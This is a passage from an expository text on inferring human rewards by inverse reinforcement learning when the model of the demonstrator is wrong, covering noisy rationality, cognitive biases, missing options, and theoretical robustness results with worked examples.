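Suppose the office worker prefers tea, and her choices follow the noisy-rationality formula with a β that the learner knows. If β is 1, she takes tea 73% of the time, and a learner that starts with even odds needs about ten drinks on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right reward. If β is 0.1, she takes tea only 52.5% of the time, and the learner needs about 920 drinks. Her randomness slows the learner down, but with enough data the learner still infers the right reward.

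The learner usually has to guess β, and a wrong guess makes it too confident or not confident enough. After a person chooses tea eight times and coffee twice, a machine that assumes a β of 1 might reasonably stop stocking coffee, while one that assumes 0.1 has odds of only 1.8 to 1 that the person prefers tea and should keep asking.

A wrong β also rescales the inferred reward, as Villin and colleagues note. If the learner's β is three times too high, it infers preferences a third as strong. This is harmless if the whole reward shrinks by the same factor, but it matters if part of the reward is already known. Suppose the learner knows that a trip to the floor below lowers the worker's reward by 1. If the worker chooses tea over coffee eight times in ten, the learner infers that tea is better by about 1.39 if β is 1, and by about 0.46 if β is 3. When the kitchen runs out of tea, a machine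 should go downstairs for more under the first estimate and bring coffee under the second.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much reward a learner loses when it uses the wrong β. Simulated people expressed their preferences over the colours of squares on a 10-by-10 grid by demonstrating a path, choosing between two paths, or stopping a robot partway along its route. One learner always set β to 1. Another estimated β beforehand from 20 responses per person, given while the person pursued four known rewards. When people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the learner with the fixed β lost far more reward than the one with the estimate, which did about as well as a learner given the true β. When people were more careful than a β of 1 implies, the fixed value did little harm.

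Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a demonstrator mistakenly picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−2β), which is about 14% if β is 1 and about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5. After this one mistake, a learner that assumes the higher value nearly rules out the true reward and favors another under which the choice was good. Assuming too low a β only leaves the learner uncertain for longer.

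Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β. They also try to prove that the true reward always fits a flawless person's choices best, whatever β the learner assumes, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the formula. If the true reward is 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, for example, a reward of 1 for tea and −1 for coffee is a better fit for someone who always takes tea. The case for guessing low is still reasonable, but it rests on the simulations and the argument about slips.

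The value of β also affects which kind of evidence is worth collecting. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were fairly rational, but less informative at low β, even when the person was equally noisy in both. A demonstration can reveal a lot because the person picks one path out of all possible paths. But a very noisy person picks almost at random, and most of the paths they might pick reveal little about their reward. With a comparison, the learner can choose two paths that the candidate rewards rank differently, which makes an uninformative answer less likely.

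In another test, seven real people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to use precisely. Estimating β from four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of evidence to request, since it could then avoid the awkward demonstrations. But this procedure depends on people pursuing an assigned reward, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own aims.

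Many methods still apply a single β to everything a demonstrator does, including the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from raw pixels, presented in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026). *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would need perfect estimates of every action's value to be perfectly noisily rational. The noisy-rationality formula therefore allows for occasional accidental wrong choices, but it does not describe a novice who has yet to learn those values or an expert who has learned something false.

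*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that, even with unlimited data, a learner that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to find the best policies only if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. A demonstrator who slips at random one time in three still meets this condition, but one who reliably makes the same mistake does not.

### Why bias does not average out

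A hiker stands at a fork. The left path reaches a viewpoint worth 2 in one step, and the right path reaches a summit worth 10 in four steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and going right is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. But the hiker looks only two steps ahead, so doesn't count the summit and always goes left.

The learner knows the map and the discount factor, and assumes noisy rationality with β at 1. It considers two candidates, the true reward and a swapped one in which the viewpoint is worth 10 and the summit 2. Under the true reward, the probability of going left is 0.85%. Under the swapped reward, left is worth 9 and right about 1.31, so the probability of going left is 99.95%. A single choice to go left therefore favours the swapped reward by about 118 to 1. A second raises this to nearly 14,000 to 1, and each further one makes the learner more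 confident in the wrong reward.

If the learner assumes a lower β, it still settles on the swapped reward, but after more choices. With β at 0.1, one choice favours the swapped reward by about 1.8 to 1, and ten choices favour it by about 325 to 1. Estimating β from the same choices does not help either. Under the true reward, ten left turns in a row are most likely if β is zero, meaning the hiker tosses a coin at the fork, and even then their probability is only 1 in 1,024. The swapped reward with a high β gives them a probability close to 1, so the learner concludes that the hiker is highly rational and loves viewpoints.

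A learner that modeled the two-step horizon would not make this mistake. A hiker who looks only two steps ahead goes left under both candidate reward functions, so going left is not evidence for either one, and the odds stay even.

The error becomes harmful on a new map where the summit is only two steps away. The hiker can see the summit and heads for it, because 0.81 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 2. A machine with the swapped reward goes to the viewpoint instead. It does worse than the short-sighted person who taught it, even though it can plan perfectly and has a map of the whole area.

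### Biases as faults in planning

Other biases mislead a learner in similar ways, and one can sort many of them by the part of planning that goes wrong. A perfect planner can compute the value of every state by starting with a guess and repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action's next step, averaged over what might happen, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model biases as changes to the parts of this formula. Noisy rationality, for example, softens the "max".

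**Discounting.** The hiker applies the update only twice, and so ignores rewards more than two steps away. A person who keeps updating but uses too small a γ is also short-sighted, but gives later rewards too little weight instead of none. People also differ in how far ahead they look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers demonstrators who share a reward function but behave differently for this reason. A learner that assumes the same γ for all of them can wrongly infer that they have different reward functions.

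Many people also discount inconsistently. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant, so its weight falls steeply at first and slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than staying at home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

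A *naive* discounter does not foresee the change of mind, so they buy the membership and never exercise, while a *sophisticated* one foresees it and doesn't buy. A learner that assumes consistent discounting can explain the naive person's behaviour only as noise or as a fondness for buying memberships. To the same learner, the sophisticated person seems to have no interest in the benefits of exercise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a similar case, in which a naive walker takes a route past a doughnut shop without predicting that they will stop there.

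Knowing how the person discounts only partly solves the problem. Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly every task that ends after a limited number of steps, some other reward leads the demonstrator to behave the same way as the true one but has different best policies for a consistent discounter. The only exception is when the consistent discounter gives the same weight to a reward one step away as the demonstrator does. This holds even with unlimited data. The proof extends their earlier result, that a change of discount factor can spoil transfer, to inconsistent demonstrators. Both results concern the worst case.

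Steinhardt and Evans simulated procrastination in a 2017 essay on misspecified models. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. One learner assumes that she plans optimally apart from some unknown amount of noise. After watching her relax for six days, it infers with high confidence that finishing matters less to her than avoiding the work. When she does the work, the learner attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that she does not care about finishing.

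People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Under the *illusion of control*, they overestimate their power over chance events. Chan and colleagues model this by raising each outcome's probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. When n is 2, an 80% chance of success feels like 94%. Suppose a climber can take a safe path worth 2, or a ledge with an 80% chance of reaching something worth 4 and a 20% chance of a fall worth −10. The ledge's expected value is 1.2, but the climber takes it because it seems worth about 3.2. A learner that knows the real odds and assumes the climber plans well has to conclude that a fall is no worse than −6. A machine with that reward will be too willing to risk falls elsewhere.

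Optimism also distorts the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues model an optimist as someone who inflates the probability of each outcome according to how good it is. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows the true odds would mistake an optimist's risk-taking for indifference to danger, and a pessimist's caution for an exaggerated dislike of harm.

People sometimes leave part of the world out of their plans. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road, where the car slips sideways 40% of the time. They then applied standard IRL, which assumed the driver knew about the ice. The learner received the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones or parked cars. It could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor, the rate of purely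 random actions and β. Even the best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had used two icy patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted one went over the first and largely avoided the second.

In this case, the learner could not explain the mistake as a preference. But Banerjee and colleagues chose the scenario to make this point, and they allowed only two kinds of bonus. A reward with a separate number for every action in every place could match how often the driver took each action, but it would do so by rewarding the machine for driving on ice.

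*Loss aversion* distorts the rewards themselves by making a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size. Chan and colleagues replace each gain r with log(1 + r) and each loss of size r with −c log(1 + r), where a larger c means stronger aversion. If c is 2, a person will turn down an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5, even though the bet gains 2.5 on average. A learner that doesn't account for loss aversion infers that losing 5 is at least as bad as winning 10 is good.

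This bias differs from the others because the person plans flawlessly for the distorted rewards. The learner can recover those rewards accurately, but they may not be a mistake, since someone might, on reflection, endorse giving extra weight to losses.

A model without risk aversion can reproduce a driver's caution about collisions only by exaggerating how bad a collision is. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) compared a model of drivers who care only about average outcomes with one that allows attitudes ranging from indifference to risk to preparing for the worst case. The flexible model captured participants' behaviour more accurately, especially where a collision was possible.

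People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. Chan and colleagues model this by replacing the sum of rewards with something closer to the maximum. Such a person prefers one great day worth 5 to three pleasant days worth 2 each. A learner that assumes the person adds up the days infers that a pleasant day is worth less than 1.7 instead of 2.

### When biased behaviour is more informative

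Chan and colleagues used these modified planners to measure how much a learner loses by ignoring a bias, and how much it could learn if it knew the bias exactly. They began with 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. They generated behaviour from each kind of planner at many strengths of bias, in records of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and then computed the exact posterior over the 64 candidates.

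Their measure was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner finally assigns to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the data and assigns equal probability to 64 candidates has a log loss of about 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong answer can do worse. In the hiker example, even odds between two candidates give a log loss of 0.69, and one misread choice raises it to about 4.8.

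Chan and colleagues found that when the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, its answers could be so poor that it would have done better to keep its prior. The damage from using the wrong model of people was much larger than the differences between biases under the right model.

With the right model, however, biased people were often easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. Given enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a flawless planner. With 30 steps, moderately strong optimism was the most informative. The illusion-of-control formula with n at 0.1, which actually describes someone who thinks outcomes depend mostly on luck, was second, and ordinary noisy rationality with β at 10 was third.

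A second test environment, a small icy grid with holes, shows how this can happen. A larger reward lies far away and a smaller one nearby. A rational person detours to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything. A learner that correctly models the short horizon can therefore infer from the short-sighted person's behaviour whether the smaller reward has any value, which it can't infer from the rational person's. If it instead models the short-sighted person as noisily rational, it infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

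The researchers then simulated a motorway, where a driver wants to merge between two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner was given that number. The first two columns of results below come from Bayesian inference over the four candidates. The last two come from a method that searches for a single best-fitting set of weights.

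| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred weights to true weights | Share of possible return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the learner gained almost no information from watching. With the shorter horizons, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The learner could therefore tell these two groups of rewards apart, but not the rewards within each group.

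The results for the single-answer method are weaker evidence. To keep the search from getting stuck on a poor answer, it was started from the true weights, which no real application would have. Also, the horizon of 3 gave the weights most similar to the true ones, with nearly perfect similarity, but the policy computed from the horizon-5 weights earned a higher return.

Chan and colleagues also proved that noisy behaviour can fully reveal a reward when optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it. In their example, one action is worth some unknown whole number and the other is worth 0. An optimal person always takes the first action, while a noisily rational person sometimes takes the second, at a rate that depends on the number. The proof assumes that the learner knows these rates exactly. If β is 1, telling a value of 10 from a value of 11 means distinguishing one error in about 22,000 choices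 from one in about 60,000, which takes more data on a single choice than anyone will collect in practice.

Chan and colleagues compared biases at their most informative strengths, which they found by trying a range. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference harder, and nothing suggests that real people are biased to the most helpful degree. The researchers simulated people because an experimenter cannot assign someone a bias or look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. Asking people what they want is not a reliable check either, since their answers may also be biased. The simulations show what follows if a bias takes a particular form, but not which biases people have, how these combine, or whether they stay the same from one task to the next.

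Even rough knowledge of a bias can help. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a learner that confused a short horizon with a low discount factor.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how well a learner can do by estimating a suitable β instead of modelling the bias. They gave their simulated people some of the same biases and measured regret on a scale where 0 matches the best policy and 1 matches a random one. For people who were both short-sighted and swayed by peak moments, a fixed β of 1 led to a regret of 0.37. An estimated β reduced this to 0.11, and a perfect model of the biases reduced it to 0.05. Estimating β brought no improvement for optimistic people.

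This is consistent with the hiker example, where the learner reached the wrong answer even though it estimated β. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from people pursuing known rewards. A hiker who keeps ignoring known summits would get a very low β, so the learner would treat the hiker's other choices as weak evidence. But weak evidence that always favors the same wrong answer adds up, so a low β protects the learner only while it has little data.

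Even a model that fits the demonstrators' behaviour well can fail to recover their reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, whose behaviour a noisy-rationality model could reproduce almost perfectly. The learner still failed to recover the reward, because these people barely respond to anything beyond the next step, so nearly all the candidate rewards fitted their behaviour equally well.

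Another approach is to lower β only for the choices that a bias has probably affected. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for the comparisons between written answers that developers use to train language models. A language model estimates the probability that a bias explains each judgement, and β falls towards zero as that probability rises. The researchers built training data in which three out of four judgements favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the varying β were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained without it. The method needs someone or something that can recognise a biased judgement, because the judgements alone don't show which ones are biased. The researchers had to correct the estimating model with 20 labelled examples of each bias, because its estimates for some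 biases went in the wrong direction.

### Facts and options the demonstrator lacked

A learner can infer the wrong reward from someone who plans perfectly but knows less than the learner assumes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to like resetting them.

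The learner can also be wrong about what the person could do. If it assumes that an unavailable action was available, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one the shopper notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is nearby. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two infers a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

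Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set of options, and the learner assumed a different set. They measured regret relative to a learner that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Options the learner assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
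|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's real options and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real options and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's real options and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some real options and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to the machine's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of almost 25. These can occur when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, but the learner assumes that all the alternatives were better. Suppose a person can choose only between two long paths through lava and takes the one with slightly less. If the learner assumes that shorter and safer paths were available, the person seems to have picked the worst path on purpose. The learner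 then infers that the person likes both lava and long journeys, when in fact they dislike both.

The choice sets in these tests were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tried one based on a plausible human habit. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a path must end, and so consider only paths that end there. On one grid, this led them to demonstrate a long path through lava, although a path ending elsewhere avoided the lava. The learner treated the safe path as one they had considered and rejected, and the resulting regret was 0.67.

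Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But in their figures, a learner that assumes too many options still does badly when the extra ones include the best option, as in the fourth row. The same problem occurs with the peanuts, because the shopper did not notice the better packet and a longer list of assumed options would still have included it.

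### Long plans and settled habits

Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner may see only part of a plan. Websites have many short records from many people, but few complete records of one person pursuing a goal for years. Even the most complete records usually cover only what happens online. They might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that follows. A learner with such data could easily infer that the student reads course notes for pleasure.

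A learner can infer the wrong goal even from a complete record of someone's behaviour. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the real goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to the goal, it may be right on fewer than 99. A learner that picks the model with the best predictions will then pick the wrong goal. If a shortcut to the real goal appears, the learner will predict that the person ignores it and carries on with the boring task.

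A model with the right goal might still be expected to predict the details of behaviour better, since people study differently for an exam than for enjoyment. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point to a precedent from language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored this structure had long been better at predicting the next word. The structure mattered mainly in unusual sentences, which contributed little to the overall score. A person's real goal may likewise be apparent mainly on rare occasions.

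Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would start again whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances, including many he has never faced. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a helpful machine should still not offer him cigarettes at random moments, because people who understand addiction would not take his persistence as proof that he values smoking. Standard IRL does not include that understanding, and even unlimited observations of Bob in every possible situation would not supply it.

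## Does a nearly correct model of the demonstrator give a nearly correct reward?

A learner might avoid misreading Bob if its behavioural model included addiction. But nobody has a complete theory of how people err, so every model will be somewhat wrong. If a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward, each advance in psychology makes inferred rewards more reliable. Otherwise, a learner could predict people very well and still be badly wrong about what they want.

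Chan and colleagues' simulations gave some grounds for hope, since a rough model of a bias was often better than none. The mathematical results seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan concluded in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that the error in the reward usually stays in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate concluded in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The two groups make different assumptions about what the learner already knows and measure error differently.

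### A tiny error in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues study a learner that picks the reward parameters θ, such as the weights on a few features, under which the observed actions are most probable. They measure how wrong the learner's model is by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability with which the demonstrator really takes action a, q(a) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero when the model is exactly right. If the office worker takes tea 80% of the time and the model predicts 73%, D is about 0.013. The short-sighted hiker always goes left, although noisy rationality with β at 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.85%, so D at the fork is about 4.8. Noisy rationality is therefore nowhere near a correct model of the hiker.

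Their first theorem shows that a nearly correct model can give a badly wrong reward in tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any model the learner might assume and any set of demonstrations, some demonstrator differs from the model by as little as one likes, in every state and under every reward, yet causes the learner to infer parameters with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each demonstrated action is the one this demonstrator is most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unlikely demonstrations.

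Suppose a person sets a dial to a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), which is highest when a equals θ. The learner sees one setting very close to 1, assumes the person is noisily rational, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and the learner has seen a rare quirk. In an interval 10⁻¹⁵ wide around the observed setting, the person's probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. They still land in that interval less than once in a million choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly.

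The example also shows how contrived the theorem's demonstrator is. The quirk has to occur exactly where the demonstrations fall, but a real person with that quirk would almost never produce those demonstrations. Hong and colleagues make much the same criticism of their construction, which they consider unlikely to matter in practice. The construction also depends on continuous actions. If there are only k actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/k, so it cannot also be extremely rare.

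### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem adds a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For any action in any state, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Such a curve has at most one peak, so once raising the parameter makes the action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and won't switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes even more rewarding.

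Under this condition, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

(2 / c) × D,

where D is now the divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. With unlimited data, the reasoning takes three steps.

1. The inferred parameters fit the behaviour at least as well as the true parameters do, because the learner chose them for their fit.
2. They can't fit better by more than D, because D is the amount by which the model with the true parameters falls short of a perfect fit.
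3. Parameters at a distance d from the best fit are worse by at least (c/2)d², because the curves bend. So (c/2)d² is at most D.

Hong and colleagues assume that both the demonstrator's real behaviour and the learner's model of it are log-concave. The three steps require only that the model be log-concave, which the learner's designers can check without knowing how the demonstrator behaves.

Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee to the office worker, and her β is 1.39, but the learner assumes 1. She takes tea 80% of the time, so the learner infers that tea is worth 1.39 more, a squared error of 0.15. If the learner considers only differences between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the bound is 0.24. If it considers differences between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound rises to 3.9, which no longer rules out the learner concluding that she prefers coffee. The wider range includes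 preferences so strong that she would practically always take the same drink, so her choices would reveal little about how strong the preference was.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is greater, as if two prizes lay in that direction. Up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. When the person goes up, the likelihood of θ peaks at both ends of its range, and a slight error in the model can move the learner's estimate from one end to the other. Many everyday actions can also serve quite different aims. For example, someone may board a train to visit family or to get away from family. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity should hold in typical cases.

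For two biases, Hong and colleagues also bound D itself. If the demonstrator misjudges the dynamics, D is at most 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the largest total error in the outcome probabilities of any action, where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. Their test grids have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the multiplier 75,000. With an error of 0.01, the bound would be 750, which is too large to be useful. A similar formula for demonstrators who discount too steeply is just as loose, so the evidence that ordinary biases do limited harm has to come from experiments.

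### Tests on grids and a moon lander

The first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 cells. A simulated demonstrator could head past patches of lava to a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer "waypoint" worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner had to infer the reward for reaching the goal, and it assumed the demonstrator was noisily rational. As the researchers strengthened each bias, the reward error grew at most in proportion to D, and it was small when D was small.

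The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had stopped training early. The pattern was the same, even though the actions were continuous, as they are in the discouraging theorem.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled games and used it as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator mixed this program with a near-optimal player. The reward error shrank as the program's share of the mixture grew, with no sign of a sudden failure.

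This last test was easy for the learner because mixing in the demonstrator's own policy moves the model straight towards the correct one, but a psychologist revising a model does not know which changes will bring it closer to the truth. In every experiment, the learner also knew all but one number in the reward function.

### Which departures each model can handle

Skalse and Abate ask exactly which demonstrators a learner can model incorrectly without inferring a wrong reward. Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the demonstrator's actual planner, each of which maps a reward function to a policy. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate also require that the learner would infer a reward equivalent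 to R if f were correct, and that g never produces a policy that f cannot produce.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The 2023 paper gives these answers for the three standard models.

| Learner's model | Right best policies if the demonstrator … | Right ranking of all policies if the demonstrator … |
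|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | takes all the optimal actions and no others | (no guarantee, even if the model is correct) |
| Noisy rationality | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is noisily rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same best policies | maximises causal entropy, with any weight on randomness |

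A learner that assumes optimal choice therefore cannot tolerate any error in that assumption, while one that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate a good deal, as long as the reward only needs to identify the best policies. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarizes this line of work as showing that an incorrect model almost always produces an incorrect reward. That summary is too strong for noisy rationality, unless the reward must rank all policies correctly.

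A small error in the model of the demonstrator often matters. Suppose the office worker likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but water stands at eye level and coffee is at the back of a cupboard. She takes tea 60% of the time, water 30% and coffee 10%. A learner that assumes she is noisily rational correctly infers that she likes tea best, but it also infers that she prefers water to coffee, so it brings her water when the tea runs out.

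The two models that allow for randomness are not interchangeable either. A demonstrator who maximises causal entropy may take a suboptimal action more often than the best one. Suppose that, in the example of the three routes from A to B, the lone route is now better than the others by 0.5. The demonstrator takes it only 45% of the time, because the other branch offers two routes. Since most trips take the other branch, a learner that assumes noisy rationality wrongly infers that the better route is on that branch.

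All the standard models fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, and even the best policies under the inferred reward may then be wrong. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would give similar best policies. To check this, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

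Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred reward by the distance between its parameters and those of the true reward. This distance can overstate or understate the effect on decisions. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the parameters greatly but doesn't change any decision. A reward function that gives 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee is very close to one that gives 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

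A small parameter error can also lead to much worse behavior in a new environment. Suppose an inferred reward is correct except that it gives 0.01 for every step spent on carpet. In a hallway where visits end after one step, this hardly matters. In a carpeted building where the machine can walk indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.999, staying on the carpet earns a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.999) = 10, so the machine never leaves to collect a prize worth 1. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they chose parameter distance because no bound on performance is possible when nothing is known about the new environment.

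EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how closely the results correlate. It ignores the dynamics, so on the slippery grid it gives a nonzero distance between two rewards that produce identical behaviour there. Skalse and Abate showed that rewards equivalent in this way can be almost as far apart as EPIC allows, which they count as a defect. But the distance is a useful warning for someone who plans to use the reward on a grid without slipping, where the two rewards favour opposite directions.

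Skalse and Abate prefer STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. It accounts for the dynamics and discount factor and works as follows.

1. For each reward, find every other reward that differs from it only by potential shaping or by redistribution among an action's possible outcomes with the average unchanged. Keep the smallest.
2. Scale both results to the same length of 1.
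3. Take half the distance between them.

The STARC distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards, including unrelated ones, are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that relying on one reward causes little regret under the other, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, while a large distance guarantees that this regret can be large.

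These guarantees hold only for the dynamics and discount factor used in the calculation. In the original hallway, the prize reward and the left-door reward have a STARC distance of 0 because they differ only by shaping, but the distance is 1 once someone swaps the rooms.

### How small an error is enough?

With this measure, Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that their earlier guess was wrong. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5, however small the mistake. The same is true if it assumes the wrong dynamics, even for one action in one state. A guarantee of 0.5 is of little use, because a reward picked at random would usually be about as close to the true reward.

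A small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong, because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor the learner assumes. The same problem can spoil transfer. An error of 0.01 requires shaping ten times as large as an error of 0.1 to do the same damage, but nothing in the demonstrations limits the shaping's size.

Errors about the dynamics do similar damage. Suppose the learner thinks the coffee machine works on 80% of presses, and the true reward is 1 for coffee and 0 for a failed press. The learner then expects each press to earn 0.8 on average. But a reward of −19 for coffee and 80 for a failed press also averages 0.8, so it fits the worker's behaviour equally well. Under this second reward, a press earns more on average the more often the machine fails.

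These mistakes need not do any harm until someone corrects the discount factor or moves the learner to a new environment. If the learner assumes noisy rationality, its inferred reward must reproduce the demonstrator's choice probabilities, so the action the demonstrator chose most often is also the one the learner calculates to be best. As long as the learner plans in the same environment with the same wrong discount factor or dynamics, the error in its reward cancels the error in its model, and it does what the demonstrator most often did.

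Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when a learner estimates the policy from a limited number of demonstrations. They proved that a behavioural model is safe against such errors only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. Models in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy, never meet this condition.

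Suppose tea is worth 100.01 to the worker, coffee is worth 100, and β is 1. She takes tea 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, she would take it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1.

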